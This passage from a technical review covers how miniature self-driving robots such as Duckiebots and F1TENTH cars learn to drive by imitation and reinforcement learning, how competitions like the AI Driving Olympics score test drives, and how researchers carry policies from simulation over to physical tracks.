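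The DAgger policy, trained in simulation, failed on a physical Duckiebot without adaptation. Lőrincz and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, domain randomisation, varied the simulator's lighting, textures, camera and physics during the demonstrations. The second used a translation network to convert simulated and real images into a shared representation, and the policy learned to drive from that representation. Training the network used 1,024 simulated and 1,024 real images, which were not paired, and the real images had no steering labels.

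Both policies drove for the full 60 seconds in two runs, one on the inner loop and one on the outer. The first policy averaged 20 tiles and the second 18.5. Speed was tuned separately for each policy, so this difference doesn't show which remedy is better. The untreated policy's published result is 4.5 tiles in one second, more than ten times the speed of the others, so at least one of those two numbers must be wrong. The randomised policy did slightly worse in the simulator, covering 5.32 tiles instead of 5.67.

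### Half an hour of human driving

Couto and colleagues had a person drive their model car around a printed mat with a gamepad. The 41 recordings contain 18,467 usable images at 10 per second, or about 31 minutes of driving on four routes. A network with 94,882 parameters was trained only on these recordings. In three physical runs of about 130 seconds each, at no more than 0.15 metres per second, it averaged 6.1 centimetres from the ideal line, compared with 4.7 centimetres for the human demonstrations. A person chose the turns, but nobody had to intervene.

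Those runs covered three of the four routes. The compact network failed on the fourth, which requires a left turn. A likely reason is the lack of left-turn examples, since the recordings contain 75 passages through right turns and only 10 through left turns.

A network with about a million parameters did worse on the same recordings and completed only two routes. Couto and colleagues then had a scripted driver complete 96 laps in the digital twin, 24 on each route. They disturbed the simulated car's movements and pushed it off its route, but stored the correct commands. Another network, trained on 2,559 matched pairs of simulated and real images, made the simulated images look like real camera images. With these 43,581 images added, the large network was the only policy to complete all four routes, and its mean error was about 5.1 centimetres.

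The added laps contained more left turns, more recoveries and more images, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The compact network never trained on the mixed data, so it might have completed the fourth route too. The large network also received images with twice the width and height. Still, the larger network did not help until it had more varied data.

### Why a low validation loss can mislead

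Researchers measure a network's error on recordings kept out of training, called the validation loss, to see whether it has only memorised its training images. They usually save the network at many points during training and keep the version with the lowest validation loss. Couto and colleagues trained their large network for 200 passes through the mixed data and tested how well the saved versions drove in the digital twin. They kept the version that drove best, which was not the one with the lowest validation loss.

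Validation loss is measured open-loop on the demonstrator's drives, so it cannot show how the policy reacts after its own mistakes. A policy can even lower this loss by relying on misleading cues, such as its previous steering.

A policy with a low loss can also drive badly because the loss averages errors over all images. Suppose one image in a hundred shows the start of a bend. A policy that is wrong by 1 degree on every image has a mean squared error of 1. A policy that is perfect on 99 images but wrong by 9 degrees at the bend has a lower error, 81/100 = 0.81, yet it leaves the road.

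In the 2019 contest, the policy trained only on real images predicted real commands slightly better than the one trained on mixed images, with errors of 0.0168 and 0.0064 against 0.0178 and 0.0070, but it drove a shorter distance on both real tracks. Sazanovich and colleagues warn against judging driving by this error. They still picked their winning network by its average validation error over all four sources, so the measure can be useful when the images are varied enough. Test drives in a twin are also an imperfect way to choose, because they favour a policy that suits the twin's particular flaws.

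### Faults that the policy copies

How well an imitation policy drives depends on the driver it copies. Random errors are the least harmful. If a person steers a little too far left on one lap and a little too far right on the next, training with squared error moves the network towards the average, and the policy may drive more smoothly than the person did. Consistent faults don't cancel out, so a driver who cuts every bend on the inside trains a policy that does the same, and copying this fault lowers the validation loss.

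Human drivers also react consistently late. If a person turns the wheel 0.2 seconds after a bend comes into view, the data pair the steering command with an image taken 0.2 seconds too late. A policy trained on these data learns to steer at that later image, and the delay of its own camera and motors makes the reaction later still.

Policies also copy the driver's speed. Sun and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations at average speeds of 4.79, 6.39 and 8.24 metres per second. The policies trained with takeovers needed about 34 seconds for a simulated lap after the slowest demonstrations and about 25 seconds after the middle ones. Only expert intervention learning could imitate the fastest driver for a whole lap, taking 20.40 seconds compared with the driver's 19.69.

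Using a program instead of a person to give demonstrations avoids slow human reactions but introduces other limitations. In the laboratory, Sazanovich and colleagues' driving program followed fixed movements through sharp turns and intersections, which works because Duckietown's tiles have standard shapes. A policy that copies this program has no example of adjusting to a bend of a different shape.

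DAgger and its variants do not correct any of these faults, because they collect more data from the same driver. Drivers also take over based on their own idea of danger, so a careless driver teaches the policy to accept small margins. Reinforcement learning after imitation can go beyond the demonstrations, as it did for the only F1TENTH policy to complete a physical lap, but the policy then depends on the reward as well as on the driver. Sun and colleagues' reward penalised sharp steering, but the physical car still weaved more than with imitation alone. They suspect this was because the real floor had different friction from the simulated one.

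## How test drives are scored and how much a few runs can show

A policy's prediction error on recorded images is a poor indicator of how well it drives, so researchers have to score it on test drives. The score depends on which measure they choose, how they track the car, and how many drives they can run.

### Four measures and a ranking rule

The AI Driving Olympics, the competition on Duckietown's miniature roads, uses four measures of lane following, which researchers have also adopted outside the competition. Zilly and colleagues define them as medians over five runs:

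- **Distance travelled** is the distance along the right-hand lane. Circling and driving in the opposite lane add nothing.
- **Survival time** is the time until the robot leaves the road, hits something or reaches the time limit.
- **Lateral deviation** is the robot's sideways distance from the centre line of its lane.
- **Major infractions** are the seconds the robot spends outside the permitted zone, for instance in the oncoming lane.

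The entry with the longest distance wins, and the other measures only break ties. Ties are common because the scoring program counts distance in whole road tiles, according to Duckietown's *aido-LF-sim-testing*. That source describes a later simulated test with drives of up to 60 seconds.

The organisers added the rule about circling after one entry got a high score by spinning on the spot. Their first version of the distance measure counted the robot's speed whether or not it made progress along the lane.

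A median over five runs keeps one lucky or unlucky drive from deciding the result, but it also hides failures. A policy that covers 12 tiles in three runs and crashes at the start of the other two has a median of 12 tiles, the same as a policy that covers 12 tiles every time. That may be acceptable in a race, but the two crashes are the most important result in a safety test.

### When the measures disagree

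Here are two invented drives with a time limit of 60 seconds:

| | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 12 tiles | 9 tiles |
| Survival time | 20 s, then off the road | 60 s, the full time |
| Average distance from centre line | 5 cm | 2 cm |
| Lateral deviation | 0.05 m × 20 s = 1.0 m·s | 0.02 m × 60 s = 1.2 m·s |

Drive A wins the competition, although its robot left the road and drive B's did not. Drive A also has the better lateral deviation score, despite being further from the centre line on average, because the score stops growing when the robot crashes. The measure is a sum over time, as Kalapos and colleagues state in their version of it. A robot that averages 10 centimetres from the line and drives off the road after one second scores 0.1, which is better than both drives.

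This happens on real leaderboards too. In one of Duckietown's lane-following tables, the leading entry has a lateral deviation of 0.69 and a survival time of 30 seconds, while an entry near the bottom has a deviation of 0.28 but lasted 10 seconds. Dividing deviation by survival time gives an average of roughly 2.3 centimetres for the leader and 2.8 for the other entry, which reverses their order on deviation.

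Time outside the lane can also lower the sum. Duckietown's record of one simulated drive lists a survival time of 10.8 seconds, of which the robot spent 9.7 outside the permitted zone. Its lateral deviation is 0.065, which would be an average of 6 millimetres over the whole drive, implausibly low for a robot that was hardly ever in its lane. Over the 1.1 seconds inside the zone, the average is a believable 6 centimetres, so the program apparently added up the deviation only during that time.

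Scoring is most misleading when lateral deviation ranks above distance. The leaderboard for a steering exercise in Duckietown's online course ranks entries by infractions first and lateral deviation second. An entry that lasted four seconds and covered no distance is in seventh place, ahead of three entries that drove for 44 seconds with the same infraction time.

This makes some published comparisons hard to interpret. Lőrincz and colleagues found that their cloning and DAgger policies drove farther and lasted longer than Duckietown's own imitation learning program, but that program had a much lower lateral deviation. Its deviation may have been lower because it steered more accurately, or just because it stopped sooner.

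An average avoids part of the problem. Learn-to-Race's *Task Overview*, which describes a simulated racing benchmark, uses the average distance from the centre line. But if a car crashes in the first bend, its average covers only the straight before the bend, where staying near the line is easy. A fair comparison of two cars' steering accuracy would use only the stretch of road that both completed.

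A small change in how distance is defined can also change which policy scores higher. Kalapos and colleagues drove a physical Duckiebot with two policies, one trained with varied simulator settings and one without. Over six runs each, the first averaged 15.6 metres along the road and the second 11.4. Counting only distance in the correct lane, the first covered 7.0 metres and the second 8.4. The first policy therefore drove more than half of its distance in the wrong lane.

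The tie-breakers can also rank a slower robot first. In the table with the 30-second leader, the top two entries covered the same distance, but the runner-up did so in 16 seconds. It ranked second because the tie-breaker was survival time. Tani, Daniele and colleagues (2020) explain in *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* that the organisers of later benchmarks can set a tolerance for each measure, so that near-ties count as ties. If the tolerance for distance is one tile, a policy that covers 12 tiles ties with one that covers 11, and they are ranked by the next measure.

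### The 2018 final

The first AI Driving Olympics received about 2,000 entries from around 110 people, nearly all for lane following. The organisers scored them in simulation and took the best five to a live final on physical Duckiebots in Montreal in December 2018.

The simulated test was narrow. Duckietown's settings specify seven drives of 500 steps on a single empty loop, all with the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. Zilly and colleagues give the number of drives as five in one place and 20 in another, and concede that the results were not statistically significant. With so many entries, some will do well by luck. If each of the 2,000 entries had a 50 per cent chance of completing each drive, about 16 would complete all seven. Competitors could also keep adjusting their programs to the one map, and Zilly and colleagues suspect that some finalists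 overfitted to the simulator.

In the final, each program drove once from each of five starting positions. A judge recorded how long the robot stayed in the drivable area and how many tiles it crossed. The simulator distances in the table come from *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (Daniele, 2023). Daniele labels them as tiles, but they are fractional and probably in metres.

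| Finalist | Method | Distance in simulator | Tiles in each live round | Total tiles | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Gao | reconstructed map of the lane, path-following controller | 18.6 | 1, 1, 1, 12, 3 | 18 | 37 s |
| Jon Plante | lane-line detection, lookup table of commands | 16.7 | 2, 0, 3, 1, 3 | 9 | 34 s |
| SAIC Moscow | reinforcement learning, simple steering controller | 18.6 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 15 s |
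| Vincent Mai | retuned version of Duckietown's lane follower | 14.9 | 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 | 6 | 23 s |
| Team JetBrains | reinforcement learning | 18.6 | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 29 s |

The published total for Mai is 9 tiles, but the five rounds add up to 6.

Zilly and colleagues report that most runs covered no more than three tiles. The count was 24 of 25, and half of all runs ended within three seconds. Gao's fourth round, the one exception, decided the contest. Without it, Plante would have led with 8 tiles to Gao's 6. The organisers ranked the finalists by total distance, but Plante would also have won under the median rule, with a median of 2 tiles to everyone else's 1. Team JetBrains, which included Mikita Sazanovich of the winning 2019 entry, lasted almost twice as long as SAIC Moscow but covered fewer tiles.

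The three finalists with hand-designed controllers and no learning covered 33 tiles in total, and the two that used reinforcement learning covered 11. This is weak evidence against learning, since 12 of the 33 tiles came from a single run. The simulator scores were also a poor guide to the results in Montreal, where three finalists that had tied for first in simulation finished first, third and last.

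Several things changed at once between the simulator and the final. The lighting differed from what Mai had tuned the lane detector for, which caused detection errors. A cheering crowd appeared in the background of the camera images. Control over Wi-Fi added a delay, which hurts fast driving more than slow driving. SAIC Moscow's controller always drove at maximum speed, so the delay may have affected it more than the others.

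Running the programs on a PC also favoured those that needed a lot of computation, as Zilly and colleagues acknowledge. On the Duckiebot's own Raspberry Pi, a large network might have been too slow to drive the robot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes a Duckietown policy whose developers likewise moved the image processing to a PC processor, because a physical robot needs each result within milliseconds.

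No run isolated any of these factors, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. In a later analysis, Daniele mostly blamed the simulator, mainly its inaccurate model of the robot's motion and its camera calibration. Testing each finalist's program with and without the crowd, or with a fixed delay in the simulator, would have shown more than another 25 runs under the same conditions.

### Measuring where the robot is

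A simulator provides the car's exact position, but on hardware someone has to measure it. The simplest way is to count tiles, as the judge did in Montreal. This requires no equipment, but a tile is about 60 centimetres long, so the count doesn't show how well the robot steered. The hardware test for the second competition, Duckietown's *aido2_LF_r_pub*, lists only distance and survival time.

Motion capture, which Hyldmar and colleagues used for their Minicars, is at the expensive end. Ordinary cameras above the road can do a similar job if the car carries a printed tag. The difficulty is that a camera measures positions relative to itself, while the score depends on the position in the lane. More tags, fixed to the road at known places on the map, provide the link. Let p_tag be a road tag's position on the map, q_tag and q_robot the positions of that tag and the robot along the floor as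 measured by the camera, and R the rotation that aligns the camera's axes with those of the map. Then

p_robot = p_tag + R (q_robot − q_tag)

If the tag is at (2.00, 1.00) metres on the map and the robot is 0.30 metres to the right of it and 0.10 metres below, the robot is at (2.30, 0.90). If the centre of a horizontal lane is at y = 0.85 metres, the robot is 5 centimetres from the centre. An error in the rotation R causes a larger position error the farther the robot is from the tag. At one metre, a two-degree error shifts the robot's estimated position by 3.5 centimetres, which is as large as many of the deviations researchers want to compare. If the error is constant, it largely cancels out when two policies drive the same route in the same laboratory, but not when they drive in different laboratories.

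The robot can also estimate its position from its own camera. Duckietown's *Lane Following* describes how the standard software does this. It finds segments of the lane markings in the image, corrects them for lens distortion, and projects each pixel (u, v) onto the floor with a 3 × 3 matrix H:

(x, y, 1) = H (u, v, 1)

after rescaling so that the last number is 1. From the projected segments, a filter estimates the robot's distance d from the lane centre and its heading error φ. This needs no equipment in the room, but it is a poor way to score a camera-based policy. Glare that hides a line from the policy also hides it from the measurement, so the estimate is least reliable just when the robot is driving badly.

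### The Duckietown Autolab

After the 2018 final, the organisers wanted to replace the judge and the one-day event with permanent laboratories that anyone could use remotely. Tani and colleagues describe the resulting Duckietown Autolab. Low-cost cameras on posts, called watchtowers, have overlapping views that cover the whole road network. They detect a tag on top of each robot, and a program finds the path on the map that best fits all the sightings from a drive.

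A competitor uploads a program to a server, which sends it to a laboratory. Before the drive, the system checks the robot's assembly, calibration, sensors, motors, power and memory. The drive ends when the robot leaves the road, stops moving for too long or runs out of time. If something invalidated the run, such as an unexpected change in lighting, the system discards it. Otherwise, it returns the scores and recorded data. A human operator still puts the robots back and helps charge them.

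By 2021, finalists were chosen by their runs in Autolabs instead of their results in simulation. Duckietown's *Join the AI Driving Olympics, 6th edition, starting now!* (2021) announced that entries with good enough simulation results would drive in Autolabs, and that the best ones there would advance to the final.

Tani and colleagues tested whether such a laboratory gives repeatable results. They used Duckietown's conventional lane follower, which they knew to be reliable, and measured its sideways displacement and its heading relative to the lane:

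| Test | Runs | Standard deviation of position | Standard deviation of heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, one laboratory | 9 | 1.3 cm | 2.8° |
| Three robots, one laboratory | 3 each | 3.4 cm | 5.2° |
| One robot in each of two laboratories, Zurich and Chicago | 6 each | 2.5 cm | 3.9° |

The spread was larger across robots than across repeated drives by the same robot, even though all three robots had the same design. A researcher who tests two policies on different Duckiebots therefore can't attribute a difference of two or three centimetres to the policies. The spread across two cities was smaller than across three robots in one room, but with so few robots this could be chance.

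It is unclear exactly what these figures measure. Tani and colleagues interpret them as variation between runs, but according to their definition, they averaged the displacement over the runs at each point of the route, then took the standard deviation of those averages along the route. That method would give a large standard deviation for a robot that cut every bend in the same way on every run, even though its driving was perfectly repeatable.

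A reliable program is also the easiest case, because a learned policy that barely makes it around a bend may stay on the road with one robot and leave it with another. A small difference in position can then lead to a large difference in distance traveled. Tani and colleagues did not test more complex traffic, operator mistakes or a faulty watchtower camera.

### What failure-free runs prove

Suppose a policy completes five runs without leaving the road. If the runs are independent and the policy's true failure rate is p per run, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵. A policy with a 20 per cent failure rate would complete all five runs 33 per cent of the time, so five clean runs are weak evidence against a failure rate that high.

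The usual way to express this is an upper 95 per cent confidence bound. It is the failure rate at which n clean runs would have a probability of just 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 runs, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. Failure rates above the bound are implausible given the test results, but the true rate may be far below it. Even after 299 runs without a failure, the rate could still be almost 1 per cent per drive, which would be unacceptable for a car on a public road.

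Comparing policies takes even more runs. Suppose one policy completes all ten of its runs and another completes eight of ten. If the policies were equally good and the two failures were distributed at random among the 20 runs, both would belong to the same policy 47 per cent of the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence that one policy is better.

AutoDRIVE Ecosystem's *RoboRacer Sim Racing ICRA 2025* required teams to complete ten laps to qualify for its simulated race. If the laps were independent, completing all ten would give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate per lap. That bound would apply only to the practice track, which teams received in advance. The organisers released the race track after qualifying.

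### Why fifty laps may count as one test

The formula assumes that every run is an independent draw from the conditions the tester cares about. Successive laps of one track do not meet this assumption, because the car takes the same bends in the same order, under nearly the same light, with the same camera and network. In a simulator without randomness, every drive from the same starting point is identical, so a thousand such drives provide no more evidence than one.

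Each of Stocco and colleagues' networks drove 50 clean laps. If those laps were independent, each network's failure rate per lap is below about 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This is reasonable evidence about further laps on that track in that room, but much weaker evidence about other conditions.

In an invented example, a policy fails every lap in strong sunlight and drives perfectly otherwise. Strong sunlight falls on the track on one afternoon in five. If a researcher drives all 50 laps on one randomly chosen afternoon, the policy has an 80 per cent chance of a perfect record. If the researcher instead drives one lap on each of 50 randomly chosen afternoons, that chance falls to about one in 70,000. Both tests have 50 laps, but the first samples the lighting only once.

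Tani and colleagues recommend testing on several robots and several tracks, and reporting the mean and the spread. A tester with time for 50 drives would learn more from driving ten robots once on each of five tracks than from driving one robot 50 times on one track, although the result for each combination would be less precise.

Training results also depend on chance, because a random seed determines the network's initial parameters and usually the order of its training images. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which actions the policy tries. Tani and colleagues warn that changing the seed alone can alter performance dramatically.

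How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to use one particular network needs many drives with that network, and its seed is irrelevant. To show that DAgger works better than plain cloning, a researcher needs several networks trained with each method. Ten clean laps with each of five networks make 50 laps but only five tests of the training method, which could still produce a bad network up to 45 per cent of the time. If the researcher reports only the network that drove best out of the five, its score is partly luck, and only new drives can show how good it is.

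## Moving a driving policy from the simulator to the physical miniature

A policy that completes every lap in simulation may leave a physical track at the first bend. Researchers call the difference between simulated and physical behaviour the reality gap. It includes a perception gap, because the simulator does not exactly reproduce the images that real light, textures and lenses produce. It also includes an actuation gap, because a physical car with slipping tyres and slow motors responds to the same command differently from the simulated car. Either gap could explain why a Duckiebot runs wide in a bend, since its policy may have misread the lane line or the robot may have turned less than the policy commanded.

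The main transfer methods differ in which part they address and in what they require from the real world.

| Method | Part of the gap | What it needs from the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the car's dynamics | actuation | recorded commands and measured motion |
| Domain randomisation | perception, actuation or both | nothing, or rough ranges for the settings |
| Image translation | perception | camera images |
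| Correcting a learned model | actuation | recorded drives, without rewards |
| Further training on hardware | both | supervised driving with a measured reward |

### Matching the simulator to the car

To match the dynamics, a researcher drives the physical car with known commands, records how it moves, and adjusts the simulator's parameters until it reproduces the recording. Engineers call this system identification. If xₜ is the car's measured state at step t (its position, heading and speed), aₜ the command and f_p the simulator's motion model with parameters p, the best parameters minimise

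Σ ‖xₜ₊₁ − f_p(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

The Cambridge Minicar turns less tightly than the bicycle model predicts. Lowering the simulator's maximum steering angle from 18 to 12.3 degrees makes the turning radii agree. This correction is right if the wheels turn less than the design specifies. If the tyres slip, it is right only near the speed of the measurement, because slip increases with speed. The bicycle model does not include slip, so changing its parameters cannot correct the error at all speeds.

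A better motion model can bring a simulator much closer to reality. *R-CARLA* (2025) replaced the dynamics of CARLA, a simulator of full-size cars, and cut the difference in lap time between a simulated and a real go-kart from 5.48 to 1.03 seconds. The same comparison was impossible for a 1:10 F1TENTH car, which is too small for CARLA's own dynamics.

Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, trained a policy to regain control of a skidding F1TENTH car. Their simulator includes a tyre model in which the sideways force rises with the slip angle (the angle between the direction a wheel points and the direction it travels), peaks, and then falls once the tyre slides. They fitted the simulator to the physical car, added its motor lag, and varied the physics during training. In 179 physical runs from three skids, the policy did better than a conventional path-following controller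 in every comparison on the same skid. It recovered from the hardest skid in half of the runs, while the controller never did. The policy received the car's state and no images, so the experiment tests only the actuation gap.

Fitting a tyre model to real data does not guarantee that a policy will work on the physical car. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, also fitted one to data from a real 1:10 car, but could not successfully deploy any of the policies they trained with it. Their car had to race whole laps, while the other only had to recover along a straight path, so the two results don't show whether the lag model and the varied physics explain the different outcomes.

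### Randomising appearance and physics

Domain randomisation does not try to copy one car exactly. For each training episode, the simulator draws new settings ξ at random, such as the direction of the light, the colour of the floor, the camera's tilt or the grip of the tyres. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return over all of them:

maximise the average of G(π, ξ) over random ξ

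If the ranges are wide enough, the physical track is one more variation. The method needs no real data, but someone has to choose the ranges.

Training over a wide range of simulated conditions can reduce a policy's performance, because the policy must cope with conditions that it may never meet. For example, the highest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius R without sliding is about √(μgR), where μ is the tyres' friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a bend with a radius of one metre, that is 3.1 metres per second for μ = 1 and 2.2 for μ = 0.5. A policy that trains with both values and cannot detect the grip must take this bend at no more than 2.2 metres per second to avoid sliding, even on a floor where μ = 1 and it could safely go 40 per cent faster.

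In an early Duckietown study from 2020, Kalapos and colleagues trained a driving policy in simulation on many different maps, randomising the lighting, textures, camera and robot dynamics. They tested it against a policy trained in the standard simulator, both on a physical track and in a simulated copy of that track. The two policies performed almost identically in the copy, where both lasted the full 60 seconds and covered 15.5 and 15.0 metres. But on the physical track, the randomised policy lasted 54 seconds on average and the standard one 45, over six runs each.

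The randomised policy covered 15.6 metres on the physical track, practically the same as in simulation, but in less time. The physical robot was therefore about 12 per cent faster than the simulated one, and some of its runs ended earlier, which the distances alone don't show. Kalapos and colleagues explain that the robot drove so far in the wrong lane because it drifted left in sharp turns before coming back, whereas the standard policy usually made more serious mistakes. The standard policy also drove reasonably well with good lighting and no distracting objects beside the road. This suggests that appearance caused much of its trouble, but the experiment changed images, physics and maps together, so it can't separate their effects.

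### Translating images, or changing them selectively

Image translation addresses the perception gap with a network trained on both simulated and real images, as in the work of Couto and colleagues. The network can make simulated images look real for training, or real images look simulated while the car drives. Yao and colleagues point out that it needs images from the place where the car will drive, and that it may alter the shape of the lane or the position of an obstacle while improving the style. A slightly shifted lane line in a realistic image is worse for training than a correctly placed line in a crude one.

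Their own method uses no real images. It relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. Changing the amplitudes mainly alters brightness, contrast, colour and texture. The phases carry most of the information about where edges are, so the method leaves them alone. Training proceeds as follows:

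1. Train a first policy, the teacher, with ordinary domain randomisation, and then freeze it.
2. For each training image I, compute the teacher's attribution map A, scaled to values between 0 and 1.
3. Change the amplitudes of the image at random, keep the phases, and convert the result back into an image I_F.
4. Blend the two images according to the map: I′ = I + (1 − A) ⊙ (I_F − I).
5. Train a new policy, the student, by reinforcement learning on the blended images.

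A pixel with an attribution of 0.9 receives a tenth of the change, and one with 0.1 receives nine tenths, so the lane lines stay nearly intact while the background varies. The student trains on unchanged images until it can drive, and then the changes gradually increase. Along with the attribution penalty described earlier, training penalizes the student for departing from the teacher's commands.

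Yao and colleagues trained all three policies on one simulated map with obstacles, then tested them on two other simulated maps and the corresponding physical layouts. The table gives average distances in metres over ten runs.

| Test | Plain policy | Randomised policy (teacher) | New policy (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map, simulated | 10.95 | 10.54 | 11.39 |
| First map, physical | 1.37 | 4.06 | 10.26 |
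| Second map, simulated | 4.04 | 9.09 | 10.72 |
| Second map, physical | 0.77 | 2.91 | 9.63 |
| First map, physical, with obstacles | 1.42 | 2.77 | 9.95 |
| Second map, physical, with obstacles | 0.98 | 2.85 | 9.77 |

On the first map, the plain policy drove seven eighths less far on the physical robot than in the simulator, while the new policy drove a tenth less far. The randomised policy averaged 4.06 metres with a standard deviation of 3.17 metres, which means that some runs went far and others ended almost immediately. The new policy's standard deviation was only 0.12 metres.

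The gain in distance is too large to come from a few lucky runs, but its cause is less certain. Yao and colleagues evaluated one trained policy per method, so they did not measure how much the result depends on the random seed. They chose the ordinary randomisation settings for performance in simulation, which favours mild variations and may have made the comparison policy weaker than necessary. They also did not test the image changes without the added penalties. All the physical runs took place in one laboratory.

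The new policy also strayed further from the centre of the lane. On the first physical map its average deviation was 0.149, compared with 0.098 for the randomised policy. Yao and colleagues attribute the other policies' lower deviations to cautious driving and early failures. That can't be the whole explanation, because the new policy also deviated most on the simulated first map, where all three drove about equally far. If the deviations are in metres, 0.149 is large, because two lanes share the width of a 60-centimetre tile and the edge of a lane is therefore at most 15 centimetres from its centre.

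Steering also became much rougher. The smoothness score is 100/(1 + q), where q is the typical size of the robot's turning acceleration relative to a fixed reference value. The new policy's score fell from 93 per cent in simulation to 42 per cent on the first physical map, meaning q was about 19 times as large. Part of this increase may be measurement noise, since calculating acceleration from recorded positions amplifies small errors in those positions. The rest would be an actuation gap, which changes to the training images cannot close. The Duckiebot evidently moves slowly enough to stay on the road despite the rougher steering.

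### Correcting a learned model with real drives

A simulator's error may not correspond to any of its parameters. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) therefore replaces the simulator with a neural network that can learn any correction. The method, ReDRAW, starts with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each command. The world model compresses the observation into a code z and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the drive will end. A policy can then train on drives generated entirely by this model.

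The researchers first trained the world model on two million steps in a simulator. Most of these steps came from a program that sought out situations in which the model's predictions were uncertain, because nobody could know in advance which situations would matter on the physical robot. They then froze the model and recorded 10,000 steps with a physical Duckiebot, about 17 minutes of driving by a person who mixed skilled driving with random but safe commands. From these recordings, a small second network δ learned to correct the frozen model f:

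probabilities of the next code = softmax(f(z, a) + δ(z, a))

Both networks give each possible value of the code a score. The two scores for each value are added, and softmax converts the sums into probabilities. Suppose the frozen model gives "turns left" a score of 2 and "turns right" a score of 0, or probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. Corrections of −2 and +2 change the scores to 0 and 2, which reverses the probabilities. Finally, the policy trains again inside the corrected model. The frozen model still predicts the rewards, so nobody has to measure them on the physical track.

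This correction concerns only motion. To reduce the perception gap, the researchers built the simulator from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the actual room, varied the camera's position and angle, and altered colours and lighting in the training images. With these measures, the uncorrected policy could drive on the physical track but veered far from the lane centre, while the corrected policy stayed close to it. Without real data, DreamerV3, an established world-model method, drove off the track in every attempt, and retraining it on the same 17 minutes of data did not solve the problem.

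In a harder test, the researchers reversed all commands, including those in the recorded data, so that an order to turn left turned the robot right. A policy not adjusted for the reversal makes every deviation worse when it tries to correct it. Only ReDRAW completed laps within the limit of 300 steps, or about 30 seconds, averaging 24.2 seconds per lap.

The researchers trained each method with four random seeds and drove five episodes with each policy. They report a lap time for a method if at least one of its 20 attempts succeeded, so the lap time does not show how many did. Even if all four ReDRAW policies had been flawless, the 95 per cent bound used for test drives would still allow for a training method that produces a bad policy up to 53 per cent of the time.

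Reversed commands are a large change but a simple one, since the same rule applies everywhere on the track. According to the paper, small amounts of data may be enough only for conceptually simple corrections. In simulated control tasks with altered physics, ReDRAW resisted overfitting with 40,000 recorded steps but sometimes overfitted with 10,000, the number available for the Duckiebot. The method also assumes that the current observation contains everything needed to predict the next one. Delay violates this assumption because a camera image does not show it.

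The approach is also used outside driving. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) pretrains a world model in simulation, then adapts it to robot arms and four-legged robots with 15 to 30 minutes of real data.

### Training further on the physical car

Training on hardware removes the reality gap in principle, because the policy learns from the real camera, tyres and floor. But the researcher has to measure the reward, put the car back after every failure, and train with only one car driving in real time.

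Siegert and colleagues trained their physical racing policy without a simulator, for 40 to 60 minutes on four tracks and then for up to 15 minutes on a fifth with an unfamiliar combination of tyres and floor. By then it was faster than one of the leading conventional controllers. The reward was based on the car's progress, which it estimated from its own sensors. An operator had to hold down a button while the car drove, and releasing it stopped the car and penalised the policy. To keep the network able to learn, the training program regularly reset parts of it that contributed little. When the researchers started on the new track without any stored data from earlier ones, the car soon drove like a beginner again, so they kept 5,000 steps of the earlier data.

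*Real-World Reinforcement Learning for Bridging Sim-to-Real Gap in Miniature Autonomy* (Riege, 2024), a thesis from Hamburg, describes a case where starting training in simulation and continuing it on hardware failed. Riege built a 1:87 car with a wheelbase of less than five centimetres, a digital twin of its track, and a tracking system with two overhead cameras. After a failure, the car tried to drive itself back onto the road and succeeded 84 per cent of the time.

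Riege tried to keep the perception gap small. On the physical car, a network reduced each camera image to the outlines of the lane markings, and the simulator drew only such outlines. Separate encoders for simulated and real outlines compressed each image into 256 numbers. Riege trained the encoder for real outlines so that a steering network trained on simulated data would also work with real input. Riege trained a policy by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes in the simulator, then for several hundred more on the physical car. The table shows the average cross-track error in millimetres for three instructions at intersections, each over 5,000 steps.

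| Driver | Straight on | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, in simulation | 12.7 | 8.9 | 16.5 |
| Same policy on the physical car | 29.6 | 29.4 | 38.1 |
| After further physical training | 29.3 | 49.8 | 27.0 |
| Imitation policy on the physical car | 13.6 | 9.6 | 14.3 |

The error roughly doubled or tripled on hardware, and the car could not stay in its lane. Further training improved left turns but made right turns much worse, and the overall result was no better.

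The imitation policy is the most informative comparison because it used the same outlines and had learned to steer from simulated data, yet it drove about as well on the physical car as in simulation. A conventional controller that steered by the tracked position also kept its average error below 15 millimetres. So the car could drive accurately, and the outlines contained enough information for it to do so. The reinforcement-learned policy had been slightly more accurate than the imitation policy in simulation, so accuracy there did not predict which of them would transfer.

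Riege suspects that the codes for simulated and real images still differed too much, or that the learning algorithm and its random exploration did not suit the physical car. The real outlines were noisier than the simulated ones. The second encoder had also learned to work with the imitation policy's steering network, and retraining it for the reinforcement-learned policy increased the error for all three instructions. The reinforcement-learned policy may also have been more sensitive to differences in timing because it received ten successive codes while the imitation policy received only one, but the thesis does not test this.

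Timing may matter more than Riege's thesis suggests. A training step took about 101 milliseconds, which Riege considers tolerable because the car, at 0.03 metres per second, travels only 3 millimetres in that time. Elsewhere, the thesis gives the constant speed in simulation as 0.5 metres per second. If the physical car drove that fast, it travelled 5 centimetres per step, more than its wheelbase.

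### Why a successful transfer does not measure safety

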